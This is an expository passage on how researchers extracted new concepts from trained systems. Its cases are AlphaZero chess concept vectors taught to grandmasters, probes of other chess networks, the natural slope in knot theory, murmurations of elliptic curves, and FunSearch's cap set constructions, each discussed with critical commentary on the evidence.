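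McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether researchers could learn something beyond human knowledge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues took up the question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Five of the six had worked on the earlier paper. They write M for machine knowledge and H for human knowledge. Probing for king safety explores the overlap between the two, but they targeted M − H, the knowledge that machines have and people lack. They give move 37 as an example.

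"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap: Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. The test is to teach the concept to another player, human or machine, and check that it helps with unfamiliar positions. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol does not obviously pass this test.

Training a probe requires labelled examples, and people cannot label examples of a concept they do not yet have. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by using AlphaZero's tree search, which selects one line of play and rejects others. If there is a reason for the choice, something in the network's activations should differ between the selected line and a rejected one.

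Let z⁺ₜ be the list of activations in some layer at the t-th position of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the list at the same point of a rejected line. The method looks for a *concept vector* v, with one weight for each activation, by solving

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

The product v · z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, which gives a measure of how strongly the concept is present in a position. The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected line, down to a depth of T. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy these inequalities as written, so the calculation needs some margin between the two sides.)

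In an invented example with three activations and a margin of 1, the preferred line gives (3, 1, 0.5) and then (4, 1, 1), while the rejected line gives (2, 1, 1) and then (2, 2, 1). The first activation is higher on the preferred line by 1 and then by 2, and the other two are never higher. The smallest vector that meets the margin is (1, 0, 0), which ignores the other two activations.

The full method also compares the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off from it at later moves, which reduces noise. Some plans are good because they avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality runs the other way. Schut and colleagues leave out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they took positions from its games in which two versions, 75 rating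 points apart, disagreed about the best move. (At that distance, the stronger side would expect to score about 60 percent.)

Vectors of this kind are easy to find. Layer 19, the layer the researchers relied on most, has 16,384 activations. With so many weights to adjust, some vector will nearly always satisfy the inequalities from a single position, whether or not it corresponds to anything a player could use. Two filters are therefore needed to separate the concepts from vectors that fit by chance.

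### Teachability and novelty

The teachability filter tests whether a concept helps a learner that lacks it. Schut and colleagues first collected *prototypes* of each concept, other positions where v scores AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one at every step. For a student that could play chess but did not know the concept, they used the latest saved version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that picked the same move as the fully trained network on fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained this student to imitate the full network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

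The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, since almost any lesson from a stronger player might help. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on unseen prototypes of that concept. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This filter, which also required a student initially weak enough at the concept, removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

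Oddly, practising on the prototypes also improved performance on random positions more than practising on random positions did. The concepts may help in almost any position, or the prototypes may have been better teaching material, since the researchers had picked them from positions that were hard even for a strong version of AlphaZero.

The novelty filter compares each surviving vector with the activations that human games and AlphaZero's games produce. Schut and colleagues fed positions from both kinds of game to the network and, for each kind, extracted a set of independent directions that span the activations. They then tried to rebuild v from k of the human directions hᵢ, and separately from k of AlphaZero's directions aᵢ. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

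min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²,

where each minimum is over the coefficients β or γ. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the vector better. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed a further 27.1 percent. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 17 passed both filters.

The researchers also made a rough check on whether there was anything new to find. They compared the *rank* of the network's activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary, for AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and about 5 percent lower, at 7,857, for grandmasters' games. At layer 23, which belongs to the part of the network that chooses the move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. Greater variety in AlphaZero's positions does not seem to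 explain the difference, because the rank of the raw input was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games (728 against 730).

In both measurements, "human" (H) means the activations that AlphaZero's network produces on positions from grandmasters' games. A grandmaster might understand an idea but seldom get to use it, because opponents see it coming. The network was also trained only on AlphaZero's own games, so its activations may vary a little more on those. The filter can show that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, but not that grandmasters lack it.

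### Teaching four grandmasters

To test whether people could learn the concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts over three phases, usually with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1, the grandmasters chose a move for each puzzle and wrote down their reasoning. In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, they worked on new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to.

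The table shows how often each grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The published paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, although these counts are 9 points apart. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), put the phase 3 score at 44 percent, which would be 7 of 16.)

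One of the puzzles shows how hard they were. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square from which it helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway, so White seems to have given Black a free move.

The reason appears a few moves later. White's queen captures on d4, and Black's knight moves to g4, opening a line for Black's bishop to attack the queen. White takes the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop take the queen, and recaptures. White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual count, without getting a quick checkmate. But Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king exposed enough that White stands better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

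Another puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move to d2, which prepares to sacrifice the pawn in front of White's king by pushing it to b4. After studying the line, the grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn push "not natural". This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3.

### How much the scores show

All four grandmasters improved, but there was no control group. After studying a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player may learn to distrust the obvious move and look for a strange one, without learning any of the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players are less susceptible to it because they search for non-obvious ideas all the time. That is plausible. When the researchers tested student networks, however, they trained some on random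 positions as a control. The equivalent here would be grandmasters who study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before phase 3. Another four world champions would be hard to recruit, but without such a control group, the improvement could have come from learning the concepts or from a general habit of looking for strange moves.

The puzzles also differed between phases. Random assignment prevents systematic bias, but with only four puzzles on each side, one easy puzzle matters a lot. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain far too large to put down to chance. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 no matter how the net gain of 11 puzzles is spread across the eight rises,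 three ties and two falls. The gain is probably still not just luck, but it is much less certain than the published standard error implies. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

"Correct" meant that the grandmaster had chosen AlphaZero's move, so a different move that was just as good scored nothing. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its choice will usually be better. But some of its preferences are accidents of training, as McGrath and colleagues had found when they trained it four times from different random starting points. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, many players now consider Black's two main replies on the third move equally good. Before any search, two of the trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent and the other less than 5 percent. The other two networks had nearly the opposite preference.

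A grandmaster who learned to predict preferences like these would score better on the test without playing any better. Leaving out lines that AlphaZero rated about equally should reduce the problem, though the ratings also came from AlphaZero. Scoring the grandmasters' moves with an unrelated engine would be a better test of whether their play improved.

### A new concept or a new priority

Schut and colleagues think that the concepts they discovered in AlphaZero often combine familiar ideas, such as provoking a pawn weakness or sacrificing a queen, in ways that depart from human principles. They conjecture that people and AlphaZero differ in their *priors*, meaning how relevant each concept seems in a given position before any calculation. AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In one prototype, most players would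 continue their attack on Black's exposed king with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to organise a defence, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The history of opening moves gives this conjecture some support. McGrath and colleagues found that White's first moves in recorded games between 1400 and 1800 were only as varied as a choice among 1.3 equally likely moves, because nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players was 3.7. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal moves about equally likely and narrowed them to about 7. Unlike AlphaZero, people seem to have started from a habit and slowly relaxed it. McGrath and colleagues warn that the comparison may be uneven, because AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner, while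 the human record mostly comes from fairly expert players.

If the difference is one of priors, the grandmasters may not have learned new concepts. Learning to worry less about material, for example, would change the priority of an old concept and affect their play in nearly every game. A new concept would be more specific, such as that a certain kind of plan works in a certain kind of position. Researchers could distinguish the two by training a player on puzzles for one concept and testing them on puzzles for another. If this helps about as much as training on puzzles for the tested concept, the player has probably learned a priority. The study did not make this comparison for the grandmasters. The student networks' improvement on random positions suggests that at least some of what the networks learned was general.

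The concepts are also hard to describe. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not clear what the queen sacrifice and the pawn push to b4 have in common for AlphaZero. They describe the concept as involving the exploitation of an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces, but that covers a great deal of good chess. They also built a graph of how the vector relates to concepts that already had labels, which linked it to controlling space and recapturing pieces. They rightly point out that any description in existing words will make a concept sound familiar, and that a truly new one may need a new word. But a vector that combined several unrelated ideas would be just as hard to name, so the difficulty is not evidence of novelty.

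Pelrine could explain the ring attack in a sentence, and other players could then use it. No one has yet done the same for AlphaZero's chess concepts. They meet a minimal standard for a concept, because a network can learn them from examples and then find the plans that fit them in new positions, and grandmasters probably can too. But they look more like new priorities among old ideas than like the Euler characteristic, which people could define exactly.

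The grandmasters did not need a new frame for any of this. The pieces, the legal moves and the goal of checkmate stayed the same, and the queen sacrifice was good for the usual reason that it gave White a better chance of winning. The researchers had also decided in advance that a concept would take the form of a short list of weights on one layer that separates good lines from bad ones. They acknowledge that their method would have missed anything AlphaZero had learned in another form.

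### Concepts in other chess networks

Someone who has a concept should be able to use it in a new setting. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this with Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. Knights and bishops move as usual and the strategic ideas still apply, but memorised openings are useless. The network they studied plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. They fitted probes for six strategic concepts on standard positions with expert labels, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their most successful kind of probe.

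| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawn | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawn | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Controlling the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the loss as 10 to 20 percent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. In this table the loss is 4 to 11 percentage points, so most of what the probes detect evidently carries over. The network's play is better evidence of memorisation, because its rating falls from about 2,750 in standard chess towards amateur level in Chess960.

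Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 80 to 85 percent in the early layers to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations "alien". McGrath and colleagues explained the plateau they saw in AlphaZero less dramatically, suggesting that the later layers might be selecting a move or computing something outside the researchers' list of concepts. A shortage of data could also play a part. Lomasov and colleagues' most flexible probe reads the activations for the whole input at once, so with enough examples it should do at least as well as the simpler ones, but it reached only 57 to 67 percent on standard chess.

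In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the whole network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, instead of looking for particular concepts. For each part of the network, they trained a substitute that reproduces its output using features, only a few of which are active at once. They then wrote rules to test what some of these features respond to. One feature matched the rule "enemy knight" perfectly. Another responds to squares where the enemy queen threatens immediate checkmate. When this feature was active, the rule held 67 percent of the time, but the feature was active on only 10 percent of the squares that fit the rule. They attribute low coverage like this to the network splitting what people regard as one concept among several narrower features.

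The main example from Lin and colleagues is a position in which White can give checkmate in one move. Without search, Leela gave the mating move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. The features showed that the network represented the bishop on d3, whose support makes the checkmate possible. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that put too much weight on defensive considerations around the g2 pawn. So Leela had the relevant concept but gave it too low a priority, the kind of mistake Schut and colleagues suspect people make. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a similar conflict in Leela, where learned priors override its ability to look ahead.

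Researchers often judge such features by how well they match concepts that people already have. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a network that imitates players of different strengths, used 93 labelled chess concepts to check whether the network's features captured the structure of the game. This method makes sense if the aim is to explain a network to chess players, but it can't detect a good feature that matches no human concept.

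Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had language models write concepts as short programs instead of working from the activations. Each program, or *motif*, takes a position and returns true or false. A model proposes one motif at a time for 100 rounds. The method normally keeps a motif if the share of positions where it is true is more than one percentage point higher among 100,000 winning positions than among 100,000 losing ones, and if it does not largely duplicate a motif already in the collection.

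To test whether the motifs explain anything, Press and Golubev compared the engine's best move with a weaker one in 100 positions from master games. A good motif must be true in unseen positions that follow the best move and false in those that follow the weaker move. It must also be false in positions where the player played the best move but then lost the advantage, which catches motifs that only describe an irrelevant detail of the board. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on these three tests.

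When Anthropic's Fable 5 came up with explanations directly, it averaged 3.1 percent. When it chose from its collection of tested motifs, it averaged 29.6 percent, the best of eight models. Tossing a coin for every position would average about 35 percent under the same scoring. The motifs average less than coin tossing because many of them are true of every similar position and so score zero, although a few score above 80 percent. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations without knowing where they came from, and preferred the ones from tested motifs in 59.9 percent of 232 choices, though the margin of error just includes an even split.

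Most of the models' collections of motifs include a lead in material and the bishop pair, which every club player knows about. Some motifs are stranger, such as one by GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, that counts only the material in a block of squares in the middle of the board, from c3 to f6. A player can read this rule and try it in the next game, but could not do that with a list of weights on AlphaZero's activations. But the motif describes which positions tend to win, and Press and Golubev do not claim that any engine computes it.

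## Knot theory: a network finds a pattern and people name the quantity

Nobody can yet define what AlphaZero's concept vectors stand for, but in knot theory, mathematicians who inspected a trained network identified a new quantity that has a one-line definition and appears in a theorem. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) calls it the *natural slope* of a knot. The team included researchers at DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney.

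### Two ways to measure a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string. Two loops count as the same knot if one can be deformed into the other without cutting the string or passing it through itself. Drawings of the same knot can look completely different, so topologists compute *invariants*, quantities that are the same for every drawing of a knot.

The *signature*, written σ, is an algebraic invariant. Every knot forms the edge of some two-sided surface, much as a wire loop forms the edge of a soap film. Recording how loops on this surface link with one another gives a symmetric matrix of whole numbers, and σ is the number of its positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. For a knot, σ is always even. One such matrix for the trefoil, the simplest knot, has rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so σ = −2. For the figure-eight knot, one matrix has rows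 (2, −1) and (−1, −2). Its eigenvalues are √5 and −√5, so σ = 0.

Hyperbolic invariants instead describe the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has exactly one complete geometry of constant negative curvature, so its volume and the lengths of certain paths in it are invariants too. According to *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (Craven, Hughes and colleagues, 2022), all but 32 of the 1,701,936 knots with up to 16 crossings have such a geometry.

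Three of these measurements matter here, and KnotInfo's *Hyperbolic Invariants* defines them. In this geometry, a flat surface shaped like the skin of a ring doughnut surrounds the knot. One loop on the surface, the *meridian*, goes once around the string, and another, the *longitude*, runs once along the string's length. When the surface is unrolled onto a plane, each loop becomes an arrow. KnotInfo's convention is to make the longitude's arrow horizontal, so a single number λ describes it. The meridian's arrow has a horizontal part μᵣ and a vertical part μᵢ, which together make a complex number μ.

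### From a prediction to a formula

People chose the question because they suspected that a knot's geometry and algebra were related in a way nobody had noticed. The team picked the signature as the target because it is well understood, easy to compute for large knots, and a whole number, which makes it simple to predict. They also picked the inputs, which were geometric measurements that existing software could compute.

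Davies and colleagues illustrate their method with Euler's formula. If a program can learn from many solids to predict the number of faces (F) from the number of corners (V), the number of edges (E), the volume and the surface area, there must be a relation between F and at least some of the other quantities. Changing the volume or surface area doesn't affect a correct prediction, so a mathematician can ignore both and look for a formula that uses only V and E. That formula is F = E − V + 2.

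For the knots, they trained a network with three layers of 300 units. It predicted the signature of unseen knots correctly 78 percent of the time, against a baseline of 25 percent, and it was never off by more than 2. To find out which inputs mattered, they calculated

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over all the knots,

where L measures how wrong the prediction is and xᵢ is one of the inputs. A large rᵢ means that a small change in that input has a large effect on the error. This technique is a form of *attribution*. λ, μᵣ and μᵢ stood out, and a new network that received only these three did about as well as the original.

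That still left the mathematicians without a formula. They could not read one off the weights, as people later could with the programs that FunSearch found for the cap set problem. They worked out for themselves that the three numbers were best combined as

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²),

where Re means the real part. This has a geometric meaning. Start at a point on the meridian, set off at a right angle to it, and go straight across the flat surface until you meet the meridian again. You have travelled along one longitude minus some multiple of the meridian, and that multiple is the natural slope. With the invented values λ = 10 and μ = 0.6 + 0.8i, the slope is 6, and the journey λ − 6μ = 6.4 − 4.8i is indeed perpendicular to μ. In the figure-eight knot the two arrows are already perpendicular, so its slope is 0.

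A linear model given only the slope also reached 78 percent. The signature is roughly half the slope, so a knot with a slope of 6 probably has a signature of 2 or 4.

### The conjecture that failed

The team first conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂,

where vol(K) is the volume. Several large datasets supported this, but it is false. The mathematicians constructed counterexamples from braids, which are strands that wind around one another and then join up at the ends. They generated about 36,000 knots of this kind specifically to break the conjecture. Such knots are far from typical, so good predictions on ordinary knots had given no warning of them.

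The theorem they eventually proved says that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³.

Here inj(K) is the *injectivity radius*, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. Halving it makes the bound eight times looser. The attribution scores had helped here too, since the injectivity radius was among the most important inputs after the first three. Davies and colleagues know from their data that c is at least 0.23392, and they think it reasonable to conjecture that it is at most 0.3. They also proved a version that omits the injectivity radius and instead corrects the slope for certain short paths that loop around the knot.

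The network is not part of the proof. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that accepting what the network found does not justify the theorem. So it didn't matter that the network was wrong about 22 percent of knots or that nobody fully understood it. The grandmasters in the chess study were in a weaker position, because the only check on what they had learned was whether they agreed with AlphaZero.

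### How much of this needed a network?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the paper within weeks of its publication. Davis (2021) argues that deep learning played only a small role in the knot result and that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. He gives deep learning a much larger role in the paper's other result, on representation theory. He also objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition". In his view, the network mainly marks many possible conjectures as false and a few as possibly worth studying.

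Later work supports Davis on the first point. *KAN* (2024) introduced a type of network whose connections people can plot as curves, and repeated the experiment with it. Its network reached 81.6 percent accuracy with about 200 adjustable numbers, compared with about 300,000 in the original network. A laboratory at Georgia Tech then got 80 percent from an ordinary network with 60 adjustable numbers. In *CVKAN* (2025), a related network with 527 reached 83.5 percent, and the two translations were again the most relevant inputs.

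A simpler method might have been enough to spot the pattern. In *KAN*'s tests, μᵣ alone predicted the signature 65.0 percent of the time. This makes sense because λ is positive, so μᵣ has the same sign as the slope. A topologist who had plotted the signature against each measurement would very likely have noticed something. Apparently nobody had, perhaps because there was no reason to expect a connection. With the network, the team could easily check a vague suspicion before anyone had a formula to test.

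Attribution gave the mathematicians the right shortlist of inputs, and they did not need the order to be right. According to *KAN*, the original analysis ranked μᵢ as the most important input, although μᵢ alone gives only 43.8 percent accuracy. Geordie Williamson, one of the mathematicians on the original team, notes in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) that this kind of attribution is apparently very brittle in real-world applications.

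Adam Wagner, who had used neural networks to find counterexamples in graph theory, defended the approach in The Next Web (2021), saying that without such a tool a mathematician might waste weeks or months trying to prove something false. Davis describes what the network does in much the same way, and the two differ mainly over how much credit that deserves. But Davis's description omits that the attribution scores also suggested which quantities a new conjecture should contain.

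*KAN* also tried to automate finding a formula from three inputs. The table compares the natural slope with two of the formulas it produced.

| Formula | Accuracy | How it arose |
|---|---|---|
| λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²) | 83.1% | Mathematicians defined it |
| A long nest of exponentials, sines and other functions | 84.0% | Automatic fit |
| 4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²) | 82.8% | Automatic fit, after people assumed a ratio of polynomials |

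The most accurate formula is also the least useful, because it has no obvious geometric meaning and it is hard to see how to begin proving a theorem about it. The mathematicians preferred the natural slope because they could see what it meant. They would have passed over it if they had selected by accuracy alone.

The original network may not have computed the slope. Davies and colleagues conclude that the slope captures all the information the network had extracted about the signature, because both were 78 percent accurate. But two methods can be equally accurate and make errors on different knots. The long formula in the table, which came from one of *KAN*'s small networks, tracks the slope almost perfectly (r² = 0.997), so that network probably did compute something very similar. Whether a network computed the slope hardly matters for topology, because the natural slope describes knots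 and is just as useful either way. But a researcher trying to explain the original network would have to find out.

Choosing the question is easier to automate than finding a good formula. Craven and colleagues took 53 invariants from a database and trained networks to predict one invariant from up to three others, trying nearly 200,000 combinations. Many of the successes were known relations, but some were not. The Jones polynomial, an algebraic invariant, predicted an invariant called ε with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 47 percent for always guessing the most common value. No known theorem explains this. *KAN* let networks look for relations among 18 quantities without naming a target. They found the signature relation again and two relations that mathematicians already knew, but no new ones. In both studies, people still supplied the list of invariants.

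### What the natural slope is good for

The natural slope is a new concept in a stronger sense than anything from the chess experiments, because it has an exact definition and helps with problems other than predicting signatures. One of these concerns *Dehn surgery*, in which a topologist removes a tube around the knot and glues it back differently to make a new space. The theorem implies that the signature controls which surgeries produce a space that is not hyperbolic. The slope also controls how complicated a surface in four dimensions must be to have the knot as its boundary.

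Craven and colleagues called the theorem perhaps the most impressive result so far from applying machine learning to knots. Williamson wrote in 2023 that it would be very interesting to find further examples of attribution leading to new conjectures and theorems, which suggests there were few.

The discovery left topologists' conceptual frame unchanged. They were already looking for relations between invariants, and had conjectured one between a knot's volume and its Jones polynomials. The new inequality is such a relation, and they proved it in the usual way.

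### Murmurations

A discovery about elliptic curves began in a similar way, but the machine's part was even less direct. An elliptic curve has a cubic equation such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists want to know how many solutions the equation has in fractions. The *rank* of the curve is 0 if there are finitely many, and a higher rank means more plentiful solutions.

A standard method is to choose a prime p and count the solutions when only remainders after division by p matter. Subtracting this count from p gives a number called aₚ. The curve above has 16 solutions for p = 11, so a₁₁ = 11 − 16 = −5. Curves of higher rank are expected to have more solutions of this kind, and so lower values of aₚ.

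He, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Murmurations* how they came across the pattern. They had trained a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to predict a curve's rank from its values of aₚ, and it separated rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 0.961. The values for the two ranks evidently followed different distributions, so comparing their averages was a natural next step. They grouped curves by *conductor*, a measure of complexity, and by whether the rank was even or odd, then averaged aₚ over each group for each prime.

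They expected the average for odd ranks to stay negative. Instead it swung up and down, with the even ranks moving roughly opposite. These are some of the averages for conductors between 200 and 400:

| Prime | Even rank | Odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

The waves also appeared for conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, from 10,000 to 20,000 and from 20,000 to 40,000. After the researchers rescaled the range of primes to match, the peaks fell in the same places, even though the groups had no curves in common. They named the pattern *murmurations*. They also used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the weighted sum of the aₚ that varies most from curve to curve. The weights followed the same waves, although the researchers had not given the method the curves' ranks.

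Yang-Hui He and colleagues credit the discovery to AI and people working together, and say that the key step was choosing how to represent and average the data. More sophisticated networks also detect murmurations, but quantities that number theorists already used to predict rank dominate their output. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer could have spotted the pattern in the data they had in the 1950s. Both murmurations and the natural slope were simple enough to find without machine learning, but in each case a successful prediction gave people a reason to look.

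Explaining murmurations has taken much longer than proving the knot theorem. Martin (2025) recounts in *Variations on murmurations* that computations by Andrew Sutherland and others indicated that similar patterns exist well beyond elliptic curves. Nina Zubrilina then proved that they occur in a large class of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions whose coefficients play the role of aₚ. Other mathematicians have proved versions for further families. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains that the proofs started with those families because they have trace formulas, which make it possible to calculate averages over a whole family.

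The original pattern has been harder to explain. *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) described it as still lacking any theorem, conjecture or even heuristic prediction. That paper derived a version for elliptic curves ordered by height, which depends on the size of the equation's coefficients, but the argument relies on unproved conjectures. In November 2026, there was still no proof of an explicit formula for the waves in elliptic curves, according to *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026).

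Murmurations have already been more reusable than the natural slope, since mathematicians now look for them in one family after another. They also come somewhat closer to a new frame, because they led number theorists to ask how these averages behave as the prime and the conductor grow together. But He and colleagues place the question within arithmetic statistics, where mathematicians already studied averages over large families of curves, and a satisfactory answer would still be an ordinary proof.

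## FunSearch and the cap set problem

The mathematicians in the knot study had to work out the natural slope themselves, because the network gave them only a shortlist of important inputs. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, returns short computer programs that people can read. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* to break two records in a problem about *cap sets*. They then noticed a pattern in one of the programs and rebuilt the search around it, which improved one of the records much further.

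### Cap sets

A cap set is a collection of vectors in which no three different vectors add up to zero. Each vector is a list of n entries, and each entry is 0, 1 or 2. Addition works entry by entry and keeps only the remainder after division by 3, so 2 + 2 = 1. Three different vectors add up to zero exactly when, in every position, their entries are all the same or all different. Geometrically, this means that they lie on a line.

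With n = 2 there are nine vectors, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding any fifth vector would put three on a line, as 22 does with 00 and 11. The card game Set uses n = 4, since each card has four features with three possible values each, and a cap set is a layout in which no player can find a "set". The largest such layout has 20 cards. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6, where it is 112.

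Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum size of a cap set grows with dimension than about its value in any one dimension. Joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another gives a cap set whose size is the product of the two sizes. Repeating this with a cap set of s points in n dimensions shows that the maximum size grows by a factor of at least s^(1/n) per dimension in the long run. The vectors made only of 0s and 1s give a factor of 2, the 20 cards give about 2.115, and the 112 points give about 2.196.

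The *capacity* is the best factor that cap sets can approach. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved that it is at most 2.756, while larger constructions raise the lower bound. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that mathematicians have no consensus about the true value. The problem is also a model for questions about evenly spaced primes, and progress on the upper bound immediately led to other results in combinatorics.

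### One function that could change

The researchers wrote a *skeleton*, the fixed part of a program, which builds a cap set greedily. It scores every vector, then goes through them from highest score to lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The researchers asked a language model to change only the scoring rule, called the *priority function*, rather than to produce a large cap set directly. In *FunSearch* (2026), Omar Fawzi, one of the researchers, calls the choice of skeleton crucial, partly because this one guarantees a valid cap set whatever the priority function does.

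The search starts from a function that scores every vector 0. The skeleton breaks ties in numerical order, which produces exactly the vectors without a 2. This gives 8 points in three dimensions and 256 in eight. In three dimensions, one line of code can do better by scoring the vector (a, b, c) 1 if c = a² + b² and 0 otherwise. Nine vectors score 1 and no three of them lie on a line, so they form a cap set of the maximum size.

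FunSearch looks for better functions by repeating four steps:

1. It picks two earlier priority functions, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the weaker one first. The prompt ends with the opening line of a third function.
2. A language model, Codey, writes the rest of the third function.
3. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the points in the resulting set. It discards functions that crash or take too long.
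4. FunSearch stores the new function with its score.

FunSearch keeps its stored programs in ten separate populations, or islands. Every four hours, it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island. This stops one mediocre idea from taking over the search. Among programs with equal scores, FunSearch favours shorter ones. The published results took about a million samples from the language model, which the researchers did not train on the problem.

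People had fixed the whole frame. The objects were vectors, the permitted step was to add the next vector in a preset order, and success meant a bigger set. The order was preset because the priority function never received the vectors already chosen. Ernest Davis, who had also reviewed the knot paper, was surprised that the skeleton was so simple. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), he suggests several alternatives, including functions that score a whole cap set. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the researchers did try programs that took the current set into account, but these did no better.

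### 512 points in eight dimensions

The largest cap set people had constructed in eight dimensions contained 496 points. FunSearch found one with 512, although only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

The researchers then looked at the 512 vectors in the order in which the skeleton had added them. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five. There are 256 vectors without zeros, so the researchers wanted to know why half of them were included. They found a clue in the code, which checked whether entries in mirrored positions were equal (the second and the last, the third and the second-to-last, and the fourth and the third-to-last). The vectors without zeros in the set were exactly those with at least two matches. Similar rules, which took more analysis to find, described the rest of the set.

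The researchers found an explicit way to describe the set without scores or a search. It closely resembles Raymond Hill's 1973 construction of the 112-point cap set in six dimensions. A plain list of 512 vectors would have been much harder to interpret, since the first clues came from the order and the code.

The new cap set did not raise the lower bound on the capacity, because it gives a bound of only 512^(1/8), about 2.181, and Hill's 112 points already gave a higher one.

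### Recipes for larger cap sets

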